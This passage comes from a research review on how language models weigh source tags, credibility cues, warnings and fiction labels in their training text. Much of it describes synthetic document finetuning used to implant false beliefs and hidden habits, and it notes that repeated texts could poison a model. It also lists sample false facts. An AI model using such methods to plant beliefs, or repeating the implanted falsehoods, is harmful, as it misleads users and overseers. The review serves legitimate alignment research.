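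Stage 2 did not reward the model for discounting the unreliable tag, because the training text contained no questions. The model's loss on the definitions was essentially the same for each tag, so it learned to reproduce both sets about equally well. When it answered questions, however, it relied less on the definitions with the unreliable tag.

A further experiment varied how often the tag was a correct guide to the stage 1 definitions. When the tag was right 50% of the time, the model ignored it and relied only on whether a definition fitted the answers. When the tag was right 95% of the time, it acted as a source's reputation and, in this small setting, outweighed the direct evidence of the answers. The model internalized wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training text contained answers that contradicted the wrong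 definitions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured that result with more direct questions, such as "What is the name of xyz?" After stage 2, these produced a larger gap between the reliable and unreliable tags than the questions about people's lives did. But definitions with a tag that was new to the model did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers were unsure why. If the model had learned to give more weight to the reliable tag, that tag should have done better than an unknown one. The result fits better with a model that has learned to discount the unreliable tag, though that doesn't explain why the reliable tag did worse than the new one. The order reversed when the researchers trained the model on the text of both stages at once.

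The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. That may be partly because the test relies on general knowledge. For example, a model must have learned that Socrates did not live in the UK to detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 7B and T5-3B, and with questions about books and films. It does not require a pretrained model or language, since it also appeared weakly in a much smaller model trained from scratch on lists of numbers and in an image classifier on an equivalent task with handwritten digits.

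The effect depends on word order and was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition. The questions gave the alias and asked about the person. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", so a definition that put the name before the alias taught the model little it could use to answer them.

### How a tag could change learning

One explanation concerns the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss on a text most steeply. Training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose $g_d$ is the gradient for a definition and $g_q$ is the gradient for a question about the same alias. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition, the loss on the question, $L_q$, becomes approximately

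$$L_q(\theta - \eta g_d) \approx L_q(\theta) - \eta\, g_d \cdot g_q,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are unrelated, the model can learn the definition without any effect on the answer.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that stage 1 had made the gradients for definitions with the reliable tag more similar to the gradients for the matching questions. They took a model that had completed only stage 1 and computed its gradients for stage 2 definitions and questions it had not yet seen. The average cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree, was higher for the reliable tag. Stage 1 had therefore already prepared the model to learn more from definitions with that tag.

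It is less clear why stage 1 has this effect. Earlier work found that training on small random batches tends to favour weights for which the gradients of different batches agree, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. The effect of the tags likewise weakened with larger batches, and practically disappeared when a batch included the whole training set. But the model's general performance also fell, so this does not establish the cause.

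The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions in slightly different places depending on their tags, and learn in stage 1 to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers. If so, its activations during a question about an alias might reveal which tag accompanied that alias's definition. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the tag from these activations. It failed with the standard word order but succeeded when the tag came after the alias. They concluded that the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. It could still be searching only where reliable definitions are stored, and retrieving noise when a definition is stored elsewhere.

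If the model loses the tag, it could treat a claim as doubtful without any record of the source that made it doubtful. Asking the model why it rejects the claim would then reveal little about what it had learned from the source.

A third way to describe the result is that the model learned what the tags mean, roughly "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation helpful but doubt that it would have predicted the result. In another experiment, they skipped stage 1 and replaced the tags with the familiar words "is" and "is not". The model internalized the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements on questions about an alias's name, but not on questions about the person's life.

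### Two invented news outlets

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested source reliability in a much larger model, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots, such as one that replies in German, and two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the finetuning text also included an unattributed description that matched one outlet's report. An outlet's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched its reports. The model was then tested on what the other 20 chatbots do, for which the finetuning text contained only the two conflicting reports.

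| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that matched TechNews (standard deviation over 5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% (2) |
| 90% | 10% | 100% (0) |
| 75% | 25% | 92% (6) |
| 50% | 50% | 60% (7) |

GPT-3 followed the more reliable outlet almost every time, even when that outlet had been right in only three cases out of four. This score and the one from the tag experiment measure different things, so the large gap between them doesn't show that outlets had a stronger effect than tags. A model can choose TechNews's version every time while giving it only a slightly higher probability than the alternative, so a score of 92% doesn't mean that the model gave that version a 92% probability. GPT-3 also chose between two versions of each claim, whereas the model in the tag experiment was given only one.

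The test required the model to recall a description but not to act on it. When Berglund and colleagues asked the model to behave the way the more reliable outlet had described, for example by replying in German, the early results were inconclusive. This may be because acting on a description is harder than recalling it. In their other experiments, which had no competing sources, models recalled descriptions of chatbots much more easily than they acted on them, and the largest GPT-3 scored only 17% at acting on them after training on many paraphrases of each description.

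### Preferences for formal style and correct spelling

The tags and outlets acquired their reputations during the experiment. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked whether pretraining had already taught models to favor some kinds of source over others. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. One version might be written like a newspaper report, saying that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing, and the other like a novel, announcing that Paris had given birth to a person destined for great things. Each version appeared in five differently worded texts, so the two were equally frequent.

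After finetuning Llama 2 7B on these texts, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain sentences that stated each version. The preference score for style $A$ over style $B$ is the share of $N$ comparisons in which the model found $A$'s version more probable:

$$Pr(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(p_\theta(s_A^i)>p_\theta(s_B^i)\big).$$

Here $s_A^i$ and $s_B^i$ are the two competing sentences, $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

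| Preferred style and its rival | Birth date | Birthplace | University | Subject | Employer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 63.9 |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 60.7 |
| Good over poor spelling | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 59.5 |
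| Scientific report over social media | 76.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3 | 49.1 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Social media over novel | 52.9 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 54.7 | 45.8 | 50.2 |

The model favoured both formal styles over both informal ones and showed almost no preference within each pair. Birth dates contribute much of the effect. Without them, the average preference for newspapers over novels falls from 63.9% to 59.9%, and that for good spelling from 59.5% to 55.7%.

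When Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version, with an overall score of 64.8%. This shows that the preference does not come from a resemblance between newspaper prose and the test sentences. The score fell to 57.0% for birth dates and rose to 83.5% for subjects of study, so the overall preference is more dependable than the figures for particular kinds of fact.

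Other models showed the same preferences to different degrees. The preference for newspapers over social media was 77.3% in Pythia 6.9B, and 57.2% and 60.1% in two Chinese models trained on translated biographies. The preference for good spelling ranged from 53.3% to 58.8% across these three models. Larger Pythia models preferred newspapers more strongly than smaller ones.

These scores may partly measure how easy a text is to learn from. Llama 2 learned facts faster from newspaper and scientific prose, and ended up more accurate on them, even when no other text contradicted those facts. Novels surround a date with description, and the tokenizer splits misspelled words into unfamiliar fragments. A model that learned less from such texts would get much the same scores without judging credibility.

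### Making and reversing a preference

Li and colleagues explain these preferences with the consistency hypothesis, the idea that a model gives more weight to the kinds of text that usually agree with other text. They tested it with sources that differed only in name, so readability could not account for a preference.

They divided the invented newspapers into two groups, A and B, and began each biography with "According to" and the name of a newspaper. They also divided the people into an evidence set and a test set. For each person in the evidence set, the training text contained one biography from a group A newspaper and a conflicting one from a group B newspaper, plus $m$ biographies without a named source that agreed with A and $n$ that agreed with B. For each person in the test set, the text contained only the two conflicting biographies from named newspapers. The model could learn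 from the evidence set which newspapers usually agree with other texts, and had to apply this to the test set.

When equal numbers of texts supported A and B, the model showed almost no preference. As the share of texts supporting A grew, the model increasingly favoured A's account of the people in the test set. When A had nine supporting texts for every one supporting B, the preference grew with each pass through the data and levelled off at about the tenth.

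The model also learned a preference when the cue was a number instead of a name. In this version, every biography came from the same invented publication, *Global News*, with a volume number below 1,000 for A and above 1,000 for B, so the model had to compare numbers rather than recognize a word.

The researchers then applied the same method to style. When the unattributed texts supported newspapers and novels equally, the model's preference for newspapers disappeared. When they supported novels nine to one, the model came to favour novels. Agreement with other text is therefore enough to change the preference for formal style.

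This makes it plausible that agreement created the preference during pretraining, but doesn't prove it. A model could instead have acquired the preference because formal text is easier to learn from, and still lose it after finetuning on evidence that novels are more reliable. Li and colleagues note that pretraining a model to test whether agreement was the cause was too expensive.

The model could learn only which claims other texts repeat, as in the toy worlds, because an invented person has no true birthplace. If the same holds in pretraining, someone could raise the credibility of an unreliable outlet by publishing many plain texts that agree with it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could reinforce each other and poison a model if many texts repeat them.

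*Believe It or Not*, a later experiment with more realistic documents, found much weaker effects. It compared four revisions of the same SDF documents to test whether apparent credibility affected belief. The first replaced all invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. The second used believable invented ones, the third removed every affiliation and marker of credibility, and the fourth replaced technical language with everyday language. Changing the people and institutions made little difference to belief. Everyday language lowered it somewhat, mainly in tests that confronted the model with highly technical text on the subject.

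The results are compatible if source and style matter most when texts contradict each other. Li and colleagues gave the model two versions of each fact, with a few texts for each. SDF gives it many documents that all support the same claim, with no rival version, so the model can learn the claim mostly from repetition and consistency. The difference also suggests that writers of training documents gain little by inventing impressive experts, at least when the documents already agree.

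### Labels on useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied whether labels help a model learn facts from a mixture of useful and useless text. They trained models with the GPT-2 design on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge each model stored per parameter. When the text contained only useful facts, each appearing 100 times, the best models stored at least one bit per parameter. One person's details take about 48 bits, not counting the name, so a model with 100 million parameters could store the details of roughly 2 million people.

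They then filled seven eighths of the training text with "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. The useful biographies still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge, or roughly 100,000 people in the same example. More training helped only slowly, and after 300 exposures to each useful fact, the model still stored three times less than after 100 exposures without junk. After 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less.

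Adding a single special token to the start of each useful biography removed most of the damage from junk data. With 100 exposures, junk data reduced the knowledge stored by a factor of 2 instead of 20. With 300 exposures, the model stored as much as it did after 100 exposures without junk data. Nobody told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that models can learn to identify which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritize learning from them, without being told which ones they are.

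The junk was not false, however. It described people who almost never appeared again, and it contradicted nothing in the useful biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead filled the same seven eighths with biographies of 1,000 people, repeated many times, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without junk. The token therefore marked facts that were worth memorizing because they would come up again. The experiment showed that a label can guide what a model stores, but not that it helps a model decide whom to believe.

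### Pretraining with web addresses

Web collections usually record where each page came from, but developers normally discard the address before training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduces MeCo, a method that places the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model reads the domain name but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% uses plain documents, so that the model also works without the domain name. Without this final phase, the model's average score on text without domain names was 50.3% instead of 56.7%.

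A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training took 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used a third less data. MeCo also helped models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and worked with three different web collections. Each result comes from a single training run.

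One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. The gain doesn't seem specific to addresses, because an ordinary model trained on more data and another trained on more carefully selected text both reached 37.8%. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to avoid popular misconceptions by tracking where they came from.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested the same idea with a different collection and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They mixed labelled and unlabelled text throughout training and used the full web address. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The advantage appeared when the prompt included five solved examples (47.8% against 46.7%), but nearly disappeared without them (46.9% against 46.7%). MeCo's own schedule gave no improvement over ordinary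 training in their tests. They suggest that differences in the data, the models and the test software might explain this.

Adding quality scores to the training text made no difference in that study. An automatic classifier rated how educational each page was, from 0 to 5, and the researchers placed the rounded score before the text. The collection already excluded pages that scored below 3, so the label could only be 3, 4 or 5. Broad labels for topic and format were no better, although they had 576 possible combinations. When the researchers combined quality scores with web addresses, average performance fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

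In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried finer labels. They gave the quality score to one more digit, so that it ran from 25 to 50, and had a language model write an open-ended description of each page's topic and format. Both labels now helped. With the finer quality score, training on 60 billion tokens worked as well as training on 100 billion without it, the same reduction as with web addresses.

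| What came before each document | Average over nine tests, with five solved examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| The rest of the address after the domain | 46.9% |
| "https://" or similar only | 46.6% |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6% |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3% |
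| The same five meaningless tokens every time | 47.1% |

All these scores fall within about one percentage point of each other. The saving in data looks large because scores rise slowly at this point in training, so gaining one point takes tens of billions of extra tokens. The researchers averaged three runs for the labels that beat ordinary training, so those results are less likely to be luck, but a difference of two or three tenths of a point means little.

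### Learned trust or better guesses

A label could help a model without affecting whom it trusts. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains this with a training collection that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to guess the source $s$ from the text so far, $c$, and the probability it gives to the next word, $w$, is an average over the possible sources:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\, P(w \mid c, s).$$

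A label gives the model $s$ from the start, so it no longer has to estimate $P(s \mid c)$. This improves prediction because the model has learned each site's style and topics, even if it treats the sites as equally reliable. Web addresses also help because their endings often summarize the page. Fan and colleagues attribute the faster fall in training loss with addresses to the model copying words from those endings.

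Gao and colleagues tested what the label contributes by replacing each domain name with a random string. The model had the same average score, 56.7%. They infer that the label mainly groups documents that belong together, since the model did not need to know what the name meant. A short description of each document's topic, written by another language model, worked almost as well, at 56.6%.

The random strings show that the gain doesn't depend on the meaning of a name like "wikipedia.org", but they don't rule out that the model learns which sites are reliable. The tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were also random strings, and the model learned to rely more on definitions with one tag than on those with another. It could learn to treat a random label that always accompanies the same site in the same way. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to prioritize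 useful sources or organizes its knowledge better without distinguishing sources by quality.

The result with the five meaningless tokens is evidence against trust as the explanation. The tokens were identical for every document, so they carried no information about the source, yet they gave about two fifths of the gain from full web addresses. In the model trained with them, attention to one of the five tokens was noticeably lower in high-quality documents than in others. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to infer quality from the text itself and used the tokens to record it. They also found that web addresses made it easier to read a document's quality and its author's identity from a model's activations, but they say they don't clearly understand why labels help.

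A model could recognize quality without using it to decide what is true. The strongest hint that labels affect answers comes from prompts. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before test questions and compared a MeCo model's scores. On common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the trivia site factmonster.com, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the anonymous forum 4chan. On easy science questions, the scores were 70.7%, 69.6% and 66.7%, respectively. The trivia site helped more than the forum hurt on the common-sense questions, which may be due to the site's format of questions followed by correct answers. The model could be imitating each site, as the persona hypothesis predicts, and this wouldn't require it to have learned less from the forum.

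Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi provide a clearer example of imitation. They amplified the influence of a label that described the text as a personal blog about fashion and beauty, then asked their model to complete a sentence about why Julius Caesar was assassinated. The model wrote that it was because of his taste in makeup.

A direct test of trust would combine the two lines of research. The pretraining text would contain conflicting claims from two web addresses, matched in frequency, style and topic, and other pages would support one address's claims more often than the other's. The researchers would then ask the model about claims that no other page mentions, without including an address in the prompt. If the model favoured claims from the address with the better record, it would have learned trust. Li and colleagues ran nearly this test in finetuning, with newspapers' names instead of web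 addresses, and Llama 2 7B passed.

Papers from 2026 have mostly treated source labels as a practical tool. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters on news articles preceded by their web address, country and continent, and found that this improved the models' predictions of held-out articles. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used labels in a far larger model, which uses 11 billion of its parameters for each token. Its developers labelled every document by content type, language, domain and source. They first trained the model to predict both the labels and the text, and later only the text, assuming it had by then learned to use the labels. This is evidence that developers expect labels to make training more efficient, but it doesn't show whether a model of that size believes some of its labelled sources more than others.

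## Training on text marked as false, fictional or pretended

A source's track record is indirect evidence of whether a claim is true. Training text can also include explicit labels that mark a claim as false, a story as invented or a speaker as pretending. Most experiments on these labels use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), because it lets researchers invent a claim, write all the text that supports it, and change only the label.

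### How synthetic document finetuning works

*Believe It or Not* implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The facts span four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | What makes it false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | An event too recent for the model to know about | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
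| Before the cutoff | A believable event that didn't happen | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle | A technical error that sounds right | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | A contradiction of basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then listed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generated ideas for documents of each type, then wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. The model being trained received the tag as input but was not trained to predict it. Without the tag and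 the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

Models usually began to believe a false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious facts needed the most. The probability the original model gave a false fact in a multiple-choice question predicted how well training would implant it, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. This supports the idea that a model learns a claim more easily when the claim fits what it already knows.

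### How deep the implanted beliefs go

A model could repeat a sentence from its training text without relying on it anywhere else. The researchers therefore measured what they call belief depth, in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use the fact in tasks that don't mention it? One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
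- Robustness: does the belief survive when a prompt warns the model that its training included something false, or when a second model argues against the fact for four turns?
- Internal representation: do the model's activations for the implanted fact resemble those for facts it learned in pretraining?

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) did well on all three, except with egregiously false facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, kept its implanted beliefs with up to 1,200 tokens of thinking, and changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

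When the researchers told a model that hadn't been finetuned on a fact to pretend it was true, the model also usually answered plain questions as if the fact were true. It did so less often when told to scrutinize its answers, whereas models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) mostly kept their beliefs. The SDF models therefore don't seem to have been just pretending.

Other experiments have found shallower effects. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compared eight models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, choices based on the false answer rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Training on truthful corrections restored the right answers but not the decisions that depended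 on them.

The variety of the documents may explain part of the difference. When *Believe It or Not* kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct prompts, the model did equally well on direct questions but much worse on tests of generality. However, varied documents don't guarantee that a model will use what it learned. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but then ignored it in a task where it mattered. The team dropped the tag at the start of each document to make the facts come up more often.

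### Warnings

*Believe It or Not* then tried to make the model more suspicious of its training text by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF before training it on the false documents. The added training did not weaken the implanted beliefs.

Next, the researchers put warnings on the documents themselves. The general warning described earlier weakened belief only in egregious facts, as did a longer version that also summarized the false story and identified the untrue parts. More conspicuous warnings didn't help either, even one that labeled the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The pattern was the same when they used synthetic conversations instead of documents and put the warning in the user's message or the assistant's reply.

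Before training, the model rated the unlabelled documents on most subjects as highly machine-written, but it still learned their claims. After training, it rated documents on the subject it had been trained on as more realistic than before, and sometimes as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found labels even less effective in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. He trained it on documents that began and ended with strongly worded notices that their contents were fictional. One set claimed that the pop star Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Across four sets of documents, the trained models identified the claims as fictional in an average of 9% of answers. Models trained on the same documents without notices did so in 15%, so the notices had no visible benefit.

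The labelled and unlabelled versions of the Sheeran claim both scored 22%, although the claim is absurd and a warning helped with egregious facts in *Believe It or Not*. The different result may be due to the smaller model, the stricter test, or both. This test checks whether the model calls the claim fictional, while *Believe It or Not* checks whether the model's answer fits the false account better than the true one.

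Penman found two ways to train a model to treat claims as fictional, so a model's weights can evidently store that information. In the first, he trained the model on answers from a copy of itself that had the documents and the correct label in its prompt. He tried this on two sets of documents, and the share of answers identifying the claim as fictional rose to 95% and 100%. His own method, Goggles, uses small networks that alter the gradient while the model trains on unlabelled documents. He first trained these networks on about 4,000 invented subjects to turn ordinary updates into ones that store a claim as fiction. With them, the model called the claims fictional in 76 to 94% of answers. Ordinary training on labelled text doesn't produce this result. Penman suggests that one reason may be that a notice makes up only a few of the words a document trains the model to predict.

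Warnings on bad examples seem to fail in a similar way. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on code with security flaws and then asked it for the same kind of code.

| Training text | Outputs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
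| Passing mentions, for example in fiction about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Every output from the model trained on marked code included the warning, so a user would at least have seen it. The model had learned the warning and the flawed code as one pattern. Enkhbayar reports no statistically significant difference between training on marked and unmarked code. The sample may be small, since all the rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so the comparison could have missed a modest protective effect. Even so, the warning clearly did not prevent most of the learning.

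### Instructions to pretend

One kind of label did prevent belief. *Believe It or Not* trained the model on synthetic conversations that each opened with a system prompt (the developer's instructions to a chat model). The prompt set out the false story, called it false, and told the model that it "must pretend as if these facts are true". When the researchers tested the model without the prompt, it no longer treated any grade of fact as true, although the training conversations had presented the facts as true.

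Putting a similar instruction at the top of documents stopped the model from believing egregious facts, but the model still learned the other facts. The instruction also substantially lowered belief on a test that showed the model the true and false accounts side by side.

The researchers' explanation is that when a chat model is trained while playing a role, the updates mainly change how it behaves in that role and leave its ordinary, truthful character alone. A warning on a document gives the model no role to play, so on this account the updates change what it treats as true. This resembles the persona hypothesis, except that the persona is a character the model itself adopts rather than an author's. However, the researchers measured only the model's answers and did not look for separate changes inside the network.

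Research on inoculation prompting offers another explanation. In this technique, a developer who has to train on examples of an unwanted trait adds an instruction that asks for the trait, and later removes the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way show less of the trait afterwards. It argues that if the instruction already makes the model produce the trait, training has less reason to make the trait general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the contribution of the instruction as

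$$A=\log\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, instruction})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer before training. Suppose a chat model gives a false answer a probability of 1% normally and 90% when told to pretend. In natural logarithms, the loss on that answer falls from 4.6 to 0.1 before any training takes place. The prompt accounts for most of the answer, so the weights have little left to learn.

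This could also explain why warnings failed in conversations. Telling an assistant that a claim is false makes it less likely to assert the claim, so training it to assert the claim anyway has to change the model more. This explanation is less convincing for documents. The longer warning summarized the false story, which should have made the rest of the document easier to predict, yet the model still learned the plausible facts.

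The comparison between warnings and pretending also doesn't isolate the effect of pretending. Unlike the warnings in conversations, the successful version asked the model to pretend, appeared in the system prompt, and gave a full account of the false story. A useful control would put the same account in the system prompt without asking the model to pretend. If the model still didn't believe the false story, the instruction to pretend would be unnecessary.

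Both explanations allow the claim to remain in the weights and return in a suitable context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found, for two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, that prompts brought the suppressed behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to its state during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the return better than similarity of wording or meaning did, though the evidence is correlational. *Believe It or Not* tested its pretending models in their ordinary character, so we can't infer from its result what they would say in a role-play that resembled the training prompt.

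### A tag that makes a model believe

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to train a model to believe whatever is inside a tag. Each training example put one fact in the tag and followed it with a document that took the fact for granted. The researchers trained the model to predict only the document. They made some of the facts true so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact.

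The main model was Qwen3-8B. Its belief rate rose from 0.09 to 0.86, as reported earlier, and the first 100 training facts alone raised it to 0.65. An answer counted as belief only if the model used the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. This rule matters because, in one test, the original model went along with tagged facts about 30% of the time but usually said where they came from.

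The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or their Chinese equivalents. At the end of the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model averaged 0.013 and 0.010. Training also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3 on a separate set of statements, so the model had become somewhat less likely to represent false statements in its system prompt as false, even outside the tag.

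A low count doesn't necessarily mean firm belief. When a user contradicted the model twice, it stuck to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but the count did not predict which facts it would stick to. The method also worked less well in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B followed tagged facts about 90% of the time, but did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief was just following the tag.

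### Telling real things from invented ones

A model trained on confident text about things that don't exist may become worse at recognizing fiction elsewhere. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, tested this by asking models whether a named thing was real or fictional and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. They used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to give Qwen3-14B a hidden habit, such as promoting animal welfare, through documents about invented organisations. These documents didn't mention the test items. After training, the probability the model assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. For Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%.

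The tag experiment used the same test on Qwen3-8B, with a smaller effect.

| Qwen3-8B | Real things | Famous fiction | Newly invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| SDF on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.063 | 0.343 |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.958 | 0.009 | 0.116 |

The figures are the average probability that a thing is real. The real things are those matched with the newly invented ones. Ordinary SDF made the model more likely to accept unfamiliar names, while the model trained to believe the tag remained more sceptical. That could be because it had learned to believe claims in one place, or because its training included more kinds of text.

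Nutter and colleagues trace much of the damage to the order of training. Researchers usually apply SDF to a finished chat model, which seems to disturb what post-training had taught it. When they instead trained a model on the documents before post-training it, the model still believed in the things the documents described, but its belief in other invented things rose by only 5 points. Another remedy, which they call grafting, takes less computation. They trained the unfinished model on the documents and added the resulting change in its weights to the finished one. Averaged over four hidden habits, the gap between the probabilities that Qwen3-14B gave to real and made-up things was 87 points before any training on the documents, 31 after ordinary SDF and 70 after grafting.

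Putting a tag at the start of each document also cut belief in made-up things from 59% to 28% in one of the finished chat models, but it weakened the habit that the researchers wanted to instil. *Believe It or Not* used such a tag in its standard method, so this kind of damage probably explains only part of the belief it measured. But its warnings, like Penman's labels, were tested on finished chat models, and a model trained on the same labels during pretraining might respond differently.

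### Fiction and satire as training text

Novels and satire seldom include an explicit warning that a particular sentence is false. Readers instead recognize them by genre, tone and place of publication. There is little direct evidence on whether models learn to use these cues in training to discount claims as readers do.

*FictionalQA* (2025) trained Llama models on documents about invented events. The models got better at predicting answers to questions about those events, but not to real trivia questions. So models can learn the contents of invented text without a general gain in knowledge, but the result doesn't show whether they took the events to be real.

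*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words. One version's training text included novels and the other's didn't. The version without novels correctly guessed 65% of hidden words in Wikipedia articles, and the version with them guessed 63%. Fiction therefore changed what the model learned about language, but the comparison didn't test whether the model believed anything in the novels.

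Satire has received even less attention as training text. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, includes serious questions that have a known satirical answer and checks whether a model repeats the joke as fact. A failure might come from satire in the training text, but the test can't establish this, because the testers don't know what text the model was trained on or how often. No controlled experiment appears to have compared a model trained on satirical versions of a set of claims with one trained on sincere versions.

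The results with warnings suggest that satire repeated thousands of times could implant its claims in a model, at least when they are plausible. SDF implants claims more readily when they are plausible and repeated many times in varied forms, but most jokes are neither plausible nor repeated that way. Accurate articles about the same subject would also compete with them. The aspartame joke from the beginning, about a man lighting one cigarette from another, would therefore have little effect on the beliefs of a model trained on ordinary web text, even if the model made no allowance for humour.

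### Stated warnings and proven tags

Plain English warnings often didn't influence what a model internalized. This seems to conflict with the finding that models rely more on definitions whose tag, a random string of characters, had proved reliable.

The difference may be in the evidence behind each cue. With the random tags, other training text confirmed one tag's definitions and contradicted the other's, so treating the tags differently helped the model predict answers. A warning in SDF only states that a document is false, while all the other training text on the subject supports the document's claim, so acting on the warning doesn't help the model predict that text. If this is right, a warning would work better after the model had trained on many claims that carried warnings and that other documents showed to be false. None of the studies here tests this hypothesis directly.

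When the tag experiment used only documents, the model went along with false facts at a rate of 0.56 even without the tag, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF models. The researchers therefore added ordinary questions, which taught the model how to answer without the tag. Penman's networks likewise needed training on thousands of subjects before they could mark new claims as fiction, though they worked on the gradient and needed no label in the text.

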